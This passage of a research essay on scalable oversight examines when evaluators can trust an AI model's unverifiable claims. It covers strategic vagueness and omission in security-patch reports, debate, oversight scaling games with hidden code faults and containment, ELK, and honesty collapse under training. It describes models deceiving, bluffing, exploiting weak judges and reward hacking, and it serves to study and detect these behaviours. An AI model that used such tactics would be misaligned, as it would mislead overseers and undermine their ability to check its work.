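A better test would keep the question the same and change the evaluator. Researchers could plant holes in some patches and choose cases where the model consistently identifies whether a patch has a hole when nothing is at stake. One group of evaluators would have the library's documentation and the skill to use it, and the other would have neither. The model would receive the same information about the patch in both cases and would know which group would judge its report.

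The illustrative figures below show what two kinds of model might do. "Good news" means the patch is secure, and "bad news" means it has a hole.

| Model | Good news | Bad news, evaluator can check | Bad news, evaluator cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but not fully certain | 20% vague | 20% vague | 20% vague |
| Vague or false when it pays | 5% vague | 50% vague, 5% false | 15% vague, 50% false |

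An honest model should hedge according to its confidence, so it should be equally vague about good and bad news when it is equally sure of both. It should also give stronger and weaker evaluators the same answer, except that some may need more explanation. As predicted earlier, a strategic model would give vague answers about bad news when evaluators could catch an exact lie, and false answers when they couldn't. Counting only vague answers would miss the false ones, making this model look better with the weaker evaluators.

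Researchers could also change the reward. If they rewarded the model equally for accurately reporting a security hole and for accurately reporting that the patch is secure, strategic vagueness should disappear and the model's answers should become both exact and correct. A model that didn't know whether the patch was secure could become more exact only by guessing, which would raise its error rate. The test therefore has to measure accuracy as well as wording.

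The test should also cover omissions. A report can mislead without hedging or saying anything false, for example by describing ten secure parts of a patch and leaving out the one with the hole. To detect this, researchers would have to decide in advance which facts an honest report should include, then count how often the model leaves out the unfavourable ones. In the weak-to-strong experiments, researchers checked whether a model's mistakes were concentrated in certain cases, but those mistakes were wrong choices, so the method would miss a misleading selection of true statements.

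Telling a model who will judge its report tests only how it responds to that information. To test the effect of training, researchers could train two copies of one model, one on ratings from weaker evaluators and the other on ratings from stronger ones, and then give both copies the same new patches. If the copy trained by weaker evaluators withheld or denied more of the holes it could identify, the difference would come from the training, not from the difficulty of the patches.

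## Can evaluators with AI assistance keep up?

Evaluators can usually run tests, search documentation and ask other AI models for help, so the gap that matters may be the one between the model and an evaluator with these tools. That gap need not widen as models improve, because more capable models are harder to judge but also better at helping evaluators judge other models.

Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch 10% of false reports that a patch is secure. She then asks a second model, as capable as the first, to look for holes and supply an input that demonstrates each one. If she catches 60% of false reports with its help, the detection probability p rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and the penalty needed to deter a lie falls from 9g to about 0.7g. If both models then improve at the same rate, p can stay at 0.6 even if the reviewer's own skill doesn't improve.

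The reviewer can use this help without trusting the second model, because she can run the input herself. But if the second model reports no holes, she has another claim she can't check. Developers may have trained the second model on the same approval reward, and a copy of the first model will tend to miss whatever the first one missed. Two reviewers who each miss half of all holes will together miss a quarter if their mistakes are unrelated, but still half if they miss the same ones. Assistance therefore closes the gap only where it gives the evaluator something she can check.

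### Why checking can be easier than producing

Most people need several minutes to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only seconds to confirm that 83 × 97 works. An input that opens a security hole is just as easy to confirm. A model can be far better than its evaluator at finding such answers and still be unable to pass off a wrong one.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate for claims that have no short demonstration. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong. A judge with time to check 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it, but if the opposing model points it out, she has to check only that step. The debaters don't need to share the judge's interests, as long as each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

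Debate can fail on long arguments if nobody can find the mistake. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, there is only about a 37% chance that all of them are. An opponent may have good reason to doubt the conclusion without knowing which step is wrong, and the judge can't distinguish that honest doubt from a bluff. Researchers call this problem obfuscated arguments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work on when debate remains reliable despite it.

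Open-ended judgements may contain no wrong step for a critic to find. A capable critic can raise objections to any software design, and the judge must then decide how much they matter, which she may not have the skill to do.

Developers can score a forecast about next week and use the score in training, but the evidence for a forecast about the next twenty years arrives too late for that. A good record on short forecasts is a reason to trust long ones only if the same methods work over longer periods.

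An assistant also usually can't tell any better than the evaluator whether a model's report about itself is true, such as a claim that it didn't recognise a hole. The assistant could try to read the model's internal activity, but the probe that Wen and colleagues used did little better than chance. A copy of the model could predict what the original would say, but it might have learned to give the same convenient answer.

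### How oversight success changes with the gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an adversary: a social deduction game, a debate, a search for faults deliberately hidden in code, and a role-played attempt to contain an AI system.

They rated the players with the Elo system, which chess uses. If D is the adversary's rating in a game minus the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

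1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

This gives 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when the adversary is 200 points ahead and 9% when it is 400 points ahead.

Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Engels and colleagues estimated how much a model's rating in each game rises with its general rating. Suppose an overseer and an adversary start with equal ratings in a game, and the adversary's general rating then rises by 400 points. If its game rating also rises by 400 points, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9%. If the game rating rises by 200 points, the chance falls to 24%, and if it doesn't rise at all, the chance stays at 50%.

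The table shows how these effects differed between games. The last column gives the estimated success rate when the adversary is 400 general points ahead.

| Game | More capable adversary | More capable overseer | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social deduction | Does better | Improves faster than the adversary | 13.5% |
| Debate | Little change | Does better on three of four question sets | 51.7% |
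| Faults hidden in code | Does much better | Does slightly better | 10.0% |
| Role-played containment | Little change | Does better | 9.4% |

Debate may look like the safest game partly because a judge who guesses would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Engels and colleagues also projected the success rates at that gap from fitted lines rather than observing them.

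The projections assume that developers can use a chain of intermediate overseers, each of which has to succeed. A chain helps only if overseers have an advantage over equally capable adversaries. If game ratings rise point for point with general ratings, and an overseer rates 400 points higher in the game than an equally capable adversary, direct oversight across a 400-point general gap succeeds 50% of the time. Adding one intermediate model raises the success rate to 58%. Without the overseer's advantage, adding the intermediate model lowers the success rate from 9% to 6%.

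In the code game, stronger adversaries won more often because they were better at creating hidden faults that worked. The overseer was no more likely to miss a working fault if a stronger model had written it. However, the faults were often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues had also instructed the models to act as adversaries, so the results measure how well models can resist oversight when told to, not how often they would try.

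In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, so overseers also have to compensate for this.

An evaluator can get more out of limited tests by keeping them secret. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) analyses a developer who prepares a model for an evaluator's tests. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set, the developer has no reason to improve anything those tests don't cover. If the evaluator draws tests at random from a private set, the developer has to prepare for everything that might be in it, including tests the evaluator doesn't have. This advantage fades as each round reveals more of the set, unless the evaluator keeps adding new tests. A similar approach could discourage false claims from a model that overestimates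 its evaluator, but it would stop working as the model got better at predicting the evaluator.

### From one adviser to two

Early results with AI assistance were encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than either they or the model did alone.

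*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) reanalysed the data and found a less promising explanation for part of this gain. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If a person knows 20% of the answers and the model gets 70% of the others right, together they score 76% without the person judging any of the model's arguments. This advantage shrinks as models become able to answer the questions that people can.

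Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments with a 2023 version of GPT-4, on questions that most participants didn't know enough to answer. Participants knew that the model was usually right. Reading its arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Extra tools can therefore make evaluators trust a model more without helping them detect its mistakes.

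A more capable adviser can also make judges less accurate if no one argues against it. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which advisers had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate. Debate had the opposite effect. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports Khan and colleagues' finding that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

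The debaters in that study could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that without such a text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at recognising right answers. Debate therefore needs some gap in knowledge between the debaters and the judge to be useful.

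Developers can also train models to give answers that weaker evaluators can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a prover-verifier game, in which a prover model learns to write solutions that a weaker verifier model can judge. If the verifier's weaknesses stayed the same, the prover could learn to exploit them, as a model can with any reward based on approval. The verifier therefore has to keep learning from solutions known to be right or wrong, so the training requires questions with known answers.

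### Debates with stronger models

Carro and colleagues tested debate with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Two copies argued for opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one.

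| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate produced a statistically significant improvement in people's accuracy, while a single adviser produced none (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the debate group started lower, so the two groups' final scores were only about 9 percentage points apart. The percentages are consistent with a debate group of 92 people, which is too few to be sure that their final accuracy was better than guessing.

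Combining judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judges' votes and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

The AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly before the debate, so they had less room to improve than people did. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. All three small open models, which were furthest behind the debaters in capability, were less accurate after debate, and Gemma 3 4B ended up close to chance. These results are a reason to be cautious about using a cheap, weak model to supervise a strong one automatically.

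*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of AI judges. After debates about COVID-19 claims, models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges. The models' existing knowledge of such a widely discussed subject may explain part of their lead.

These experiments assigned each debater a side. They don't show what a model would learn if developers rewarded it for winning, but Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that tried this. In one, training with a weaker AI judge made answers to math problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning reward through flaws in the scoring) than standard training on another model's feedback.

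### When the evaluator is easy to persuade

A debate judge rewards whichever side convinces her, so debate works only if true arguments tend to be more convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026, since revised) measured how well AI models persuade when nobody argues against them. Participants discussed British policy questions by text with either a person or an AI model, and rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after.

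The AI models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, participants could donate up to £1 to a charity. Talking to the AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

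Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also hardly noticed falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

An evaluator who feels convinced by a model has only weak evidence that it is right. If she has time to check four claims, she can check a third of a 12-claim answer but only about a ninth of a 37-claim one. A model rewarded for convincing her could learn to add more claims whether or not they are true.

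These results are more worrying for evaluators who rely on one adviser than for those who judge a debate. The participants were giving opinions on policies, not trying to find a correct answer, and nobody had a reason to point out false claims. In a debate, both models can produce claims equally fast, and a word limit like the one in Carro and colleagues' experiment restricts how many each can make.

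The AI models' persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again 5 to 10 months later. This fading would not help if an evaluator's scores had already been used in training.

### Hundreds of proofs, some of them machine-checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that allows a computer to check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof might contain errors.

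A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts. None of these accounts suggests that the model had recognised the error, so there is no sign of deception.

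Independent checking is slow even for specialists. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

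Some manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand a paper on one of his favourite problems. The author also asked ChatGPT about one of the most prominent results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". ChatGPT could be right, or it could have failed to follow a correct proof, and somebody would have to check its objection to find out.

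Lean checks proofs mechanically, so evaluators don't have to trust the model that wrote a proof or an AI assistant's opinion of it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance. For example, if a definition accidentally rules out every object it was meant to describe, a theorem about those objects can pass the check even though it applies to nothing. A mathematician must therefore read the definitions and the theorem statement, but this usually takes far less work than reading the proof and doesn't get harder as the model's proofs get longer.

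## What would have to stay aligned when checking fails?

A proof checker helps only when a model's claim comes with something it can check. Otherwise, the model's honesty depends on how well the model does if the evaluator acts on the truth, and on whether training has made it disposed to avoid false statements.

### Agreement about a single claim

Honesty about one claim needs much less than shared goals. A model might want a longer deadline or a different programming language than its reviewer does, and still have no reason to lie about a security hole. It only has to prefer, whatever the truth is, that the reviewer respond to the truth and not to a false claim it could make instead. If a(s) is what the receiver does when it believes that s is the case, and U is the sender's payoff, the condition is

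U(a(s), s) ≥ U(a(s′), s)

for every true s and every false s′.

A model that earns reward whenever the reviewer accepts its patch meets this condition only when the patch is secure. The condition can also hold for rough claims but not exact ones. For example, a model that wants 4 more hours of testing than the software needs will overstate an exact figure, but it has no reason to say 90 hours when the software needs 10.

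Godfrey-Smith and Martínez measure common interest with C, an average over all the facts. With three possible facts and three possible responses, each fact gives three pairs of responses to compare, or nine comparisons in all. C is the share of these comparisons in which sender and receiver rank the two responses the same way, so it runs from 0 for complete conflict to 1 for complete agreement.

A game from Shea and colleagues shows why a high average is not enough. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

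| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Fact 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Fact 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The two sides disagree about only two of the nine pairs, so C is 0.78. In equilibrium, the sender honestly reveals whether fact 3 holds but uses one message for facts 1 and 2. After that shared message, the receiver chooses response 3 and gets 8, because guessing between the other two responses would bring it only 5 on average. The sender withholds which of the two facts holds because the receiver would otherwise choose the response that gives the receiver 10 and the sender 2.

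C can also be fairly high for a model that always wants approval. Suppose a patch may be secure, have a minor hole or have a serious one, and the reviewer can accept it, ask for changes or reject it. The model always prefers acceptance to changes and changes to rejection. The reviewer shares that ranking if the patch is secure, reverses it if the hole is serious, and would rather ask for changes if the hole is minor. C is then 0.56, but most of the agreement concerns secure patches, where the model would get approval by telling the truth anyway. To learn whether a model has reason to be honest, developers should therefore look at the facts it would rather hide. They could change the reward for admitting those facts while keeping the facts fixed, as in the earlier test for strategic vagueness.

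### How much survives when interests conflict

In the game where 0.67 of a possible 1.58 bits of information survived with C at zero, the messages work because they are ambiguous. When the first fact holds, one response is worth 5 to each side. Another would give the receiver 6 and the sender nothing. But when the second fact holds, the sender uses the same message half the time, and the second response would then earn the receiver nothing. The receiver therefore does better by choosing the first response.

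Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found that the most informative equilibrium at each level of C carried more information as C rose, but carried quite a lot even at the lowest levels. But one game with a high C had an equilibrium that carried only 0.03 bits. Even complete agreement doesn't guarantee communication, because in about a ninth of such games one response is best whatever the facts are, so the receiver has no use for a message.

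These results contradict the claim that only shared interest can keep messages informative when the messages don't themselves affect payoffs and nobody can check them. They are weaker evidence about honesty. C ignores the size of payoffs, so it can miss the interest two parties share in a compromise that each values at 5 out of 6. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez still found a game with no common interest and some information under a stricter measure that partly accounts for this. However, they don't claim that messages stay informative when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

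The exceptions were also rare, and the ones described require both sides to randomise in particular proportions. An evaluator who can't judge a model's claims is unlikely to know the payoffs well enough to do this. So a developer who can't check a model's claims should not count on them to be informative when there is a strong conflict of interest.

### A disposition against lying

A trained disposition against false statements works differently, because it doesn't depend on the evaluator's response. Let c be what a lie costs the model because of this disposition. Honesty then holds when

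c + pF ≥ (1 − p)g

If the reviewer never catches a lie, the condition becomes c ≥ g. In the earlier scoring example, a believed lie gained 4 points and a detected one lost 6, so a disposition worth 5 points would keep the model honest without any detection. If larger jobs doubled the gain to 8, the same disposition would no longer be enough by itself, and the reviewer would have to catch about 21% of lies.

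Evaluators can easily mistake honesty that depends on the expected reward for a disposition to stay honest when checking fails. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that the late-stage o3 model, whose behaviour depended on what it believed about the grader, broke its promises in only 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A test of honesty could miss this dependence if the model recognises what is being tested.

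Theory alone couldn't determine how long honest behaviour lasts once training rewards false reports. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this question in small models. In one task, the model judges whether a program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which no number of tests can prove. The model receives a reward of b for every answer of "correct", r for a working counterexample and nothing for a failed one.

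Suppose a model reviewing a buggy program gets a reward r if it gives a counterexample that the checker accepts, and a reward b if it bluffs by calling the program "correct", which goes unchecked. If the checker accepts a fraction v of the model's counterexamples, the average reward for honesty is vr, so the model should stay honest when vr is greater than b. One code model started with a v of 0.735, so the reward for a working counterexample had to be more than about 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

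Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on two code models, on a logic task and on school mathematics where the model could say "I don't know". They counted honesty as collapsed if the model gave an honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant cases. No run that started above the threshold had collapsed at the end. Most runs that started below it did collapse, but some just under the threshold did not, because the model learned to produce valid evidence before bluffing took over. When the researchers replaced the checker with random rewards of the same average size, every run below the threshold collapsed.

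Increasing the reward for honest verdicts did not always help. At a vr/b of 3, the two code models described about half of the correct programs as buggy. Starting with a high reward and then lowering it worked better. On the harder version of the logic task, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a vr/b of 0.92, while models trained at that ratio from the start were at most 47% honest after 160 training steps.

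In this setting, a more capable model gains more from honesty because it finds working counterexamples more often. It loses that advantage if its evidence becomes too complicated for the checker to accept. The models had at most a few billion parameters and no broad honesty training beforehand, so a stronger disposition to be honest might last longer. Still, their honest behaviour disappeared in only 160 steps.

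The knowledge seems to have survived. On the easier logic task, a probe fitted before the training could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity after honesty had collapsed. Wen and colleagues' probe failed to do this, so the result may depend on how the falsehoods arose.

### Two reporters with the same score

Developers can train honesty directly only on claims they can check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use the example of an AI system that guards a diamond to illustrate the problem of whether that honesty carries over to claims developers can't check.

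The system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose a sequence whose predicted footage looks good. A sequence too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. To predict that footage correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, but people see only the predicted footage.

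Suppose developers add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions using this internal computation, and train it on cases simple enough for people to know what happened. This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator translates what the model represents about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

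If a clumsy thief covers the camera and walks out with the diamond, both reporters report that it is gone. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. Then the direct translator still reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

If people label every training case correctly, the direct translator and the simulator both match every label and get the same score, so the training data can't separate them. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 cases, the simulator still matches every label, but the direct translator disagrees with those 20, so each labelling error favours the simulator.

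Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the simulator, and they look for a method that would work even in the worst case. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that a person would consider possible, then describe it, so its answers would vary without being more honest.

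*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem mathematically. It defines an answer as truthful if it is true, and honest if the model assigns it the highest probability of being true. Under suitable conditions, a capable enough model is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers would seem to be enough to make it honest.

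They then prove two results about models that would earn the highest possible reward however circumstances changed. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the model can learn to predict them, every such model will report what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that does this.

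The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely, and it assumes that the training method doesn't favor any of the models that perform equally well. Real training may find some of them more easily than others, though nobody knows which. The result also doesn't cover methods that examine the model's internals. The first result is more worrying for evaluators who are falling behind, because they make more mistakes and a more capable model is better at predicting them.

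### What happens when the supervision runs out

Early experiments suggested that a model's own knowledge could win out over a weak supervisor's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong student's own best performance the student recovered:

recovered share = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

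The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75% when it trains on the teacher's labels, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

On language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that weaker model and a GPT-4 model trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that encouraged confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer when the student had to predict which of ChatGPT's responses people would prefer, a task closer to what evaluators do in training. No method worked in every setting.

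Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their students may have had an easier task than future models will. First, the students had probably learned little about how a small model makes mistakes, so they had little opportunity to become good simulators of their teacher, in the sense of the vault example. A future model will know a great deal about human mistakes and could imitate them more readily. Second, the students had seen human-level answers to such tasks before the experiment, whereas nobody can give a future model examples of knowledge that people lack.

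*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also finds, in a theoretical analysis, that the student's performance depends on the teacher being reasonably accurate and well calibrated. It warns that a student trained too long begins to fit the teacher's errors.

Another approach does not use the teacher's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods can match or exceed human supervision, even for training a general assistant. One method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another.

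Consistency doesn't guarantee truth, however, since a political party's beliefs or a mistaken reviewer's can be consistent too. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested what these methods pick up when something else stands out more than truth. The researchers gave Llama models pairs of right and wrong solutions to math problems and added a remark that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution instead usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

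In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. All but one type of method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. This resembles the human simulator's failure, because the labels were consistent but answered a different question from the one in the prompt.

One result was more encouraging. The researchers trained a probe only to recognise which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. It ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with the larger Llama model and 67% with the smaller one, where chance is 50%. The probe's training on trivial claims carried over to a harder and quite different task, and did so better in the more capable model. But the same kind of probe lost accuracy on the math problems when a character's opinion was present,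 so one success can't establish that it tracks truth.

The methods were also too confident about questions with no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures may go unnoticed, because people would most want to use these methods when they have no correct answers to check the results against. The study used models from 2024, didn't cover every method, and didn't consider models that might interfere with attempts to read their knowledge.

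*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using a model's ability to simulate evaluators. During training, the model learns what evaluators of different quality would approve, with each evaluator's quality stated. After training, developers ask it for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. This works only if the model extends the pattern beyond the best evaluator it was trained with, so the method also depends on generalizing from claims that can be checked to claims that can't.

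### Training models to own up

Developers can also train a model to report on its own conduct. OpenAI's confessions method, which *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes, has the model write a confession after its main answer. The reward for an honest confession is separate from the reward for the task. Manas Joglekar and colleagues reported in 2025 that the confessions rarely left out misbehaviour.

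Scoring the confession separately reduces the gain from hiding a fault. In the earlier scoring example, admitting a security hole lowered the score from 10 to 6. If the model admits it in a confession that can't affect the patch's score, it loses nothing. But the model may still gain by writing a misleading report first, and an evaluator must still recognise honest confessions to reward them. A low rate of missed misbehaviour also includes only misbehaviour the researchers could identify.

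*Split Personality Training* also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions. The models then became more willing to admit hidden objectives they had been given. This suggests that willingness to admit things can carry over from easy cases to harder ones. However, the researchers knew about the hidden objectives, and a model might treat the two kinds of question as similar because both ask for an admission.

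General honesty training has had smaller effects elsewhere. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asked censored models, which can give untruthful answers about things they know, whether their own responses were deceptive. Honesty training made one Qwen model slightly better at judging this, but not another. Asking the model was already a strong method without that training.

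Honesty varies a great deal between models of similar ability. *K-Bench* (2026) gave models real requests from scientists and found overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. The rate did not follow overall capability. A GPT-5.6 model overclaimed in 9.7% of assessments and Claude Opus 5 in 32.6%, although their overall scores were almost the same. The benchmark can't show which training choices caused the difference. It also covers claims that a judge could check against the model's files and sources, so a low rate doesn't show that the model is equally careful about claims nobody can check.

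### Relying on an AI whose alignment is unknown

Evaluators may have to decide how much to rely on a model before any of these questions are settled. The earlier comparison of talk and delegation assumed that the user knew the model's bias. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a designer who doesn't know whether an AI's goals are the same as the designer's or the opposite.

Their example is a medical treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows from past data that 40% of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. The designer gives the AI an attribute that divides the patients into two groups and asks how many in each group need treatment. The AI's answer must agree with the overall rate of 40%.

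Suppose the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the smaller group consists of exactly those who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the designer gains 0.4 per patient on average. A misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This also adds up to 40% of all patients, so the designer can't detect the lie. The designer then treats the 60% who don't need it and loses 0.6 per patient on average.

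The designer can limit the damage by choosing an attribute that singles out fewer patients. If it singles out just under 20%, the AI can no longer persuade the designer to treat everyone else. At least half of those remaining patients would have to need treatment, which is over 40% of all patients. The best choice depends on how likely the AI is to be misaligned.

| Patients singled out | Result if AI is aligned | Result if AI is misaligned | Best choice if chance of misalignment is |
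|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

If fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the designer has no reason to choose the middle option. The best choice is to give the AI full scope if it is more likely to be aligned than not, and no scope otherwise.

A designer who knows more about the attribute can make more use of an AI that may be misaligned. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. In the basic model, the designer gains nothing on average by consulting it. Now suppose the designer can choose an attribute that might prove that a patient needs treatment but could never rule it out. By Fudenberg and Liang's formula, the best such attribute singles out about 16% of patients and leaves at least a 16% chance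 of need in every group. The designer then gains 0.16 if the AI is aligned and loses 0.11 if it is misaligned.

The designer in this model never checks an individual claim, but is protected by knowing the overall rate and limiting how many decisions the AI can influence. A software company could do the same if past audits had shown what share of its patches have security holes. But it would have no such figure for a new kind of software, and an AI system that changed how people write code could make the old figure wrong.

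The model also leaves out much of the problem. Its AI either fully shares or fully opposes the designer's goals, but an AI trained for approval would usually be somewhere in between. The designer makes only one decision, so neither side can learn from experience. The results in the table also assume that the attribute is as useful, or as easy to misuse, as possible. And the designer must still estimate the chance that the AI is misaligned.

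Repeated tests could help with that estimate. Fudenberg and Liang cite a 2024 analysis by Chen and colleagues in which the AI can't tell whether a task is a test or real and doesn't fully remember earlier tasks. With enough tests, a misaligned AI either reveals its misalignment or has to behave well throughout. This protection lasts only as long as the AI can't recognise the tests.

The table sets out what would have to hold for evaluators to rely on claims they can't check.

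| Condition | What could break it as capability grows | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model does at least as well when the evaluator responds to the truth about this claim | Larger jobs raise the gain from a false report, or the reward follows the evaluator's mistakes | How often the model's answer changes when its consequences change and the facts do not |
| The disposition against lying outweighs the gain | Later training pays more for unchecked claims than for evidence, or the evidence becomes too complex to check | Honesty on cases with known answers throughout training, and the value of vr/b |
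| Honesty on checkable claims carries over to others | The model learns to predict the evaluator's mistakes | Whether answers follow the truth or the weaker evaluator's belief where a stronger evaluator, kept out of training, knows that they differ |
| Honesty doesn't depend on expecting a test | The model gets better at recognising tests | The difference in false reports when the model believes that honesty is or isn't rewarded |
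| Reliance stays within what the evaluator can afford to lose | New tasks have no known base rate, or the AI influences more decisions at once | Error rates from independent audits, and the share of decisions a misaligned AI could change |
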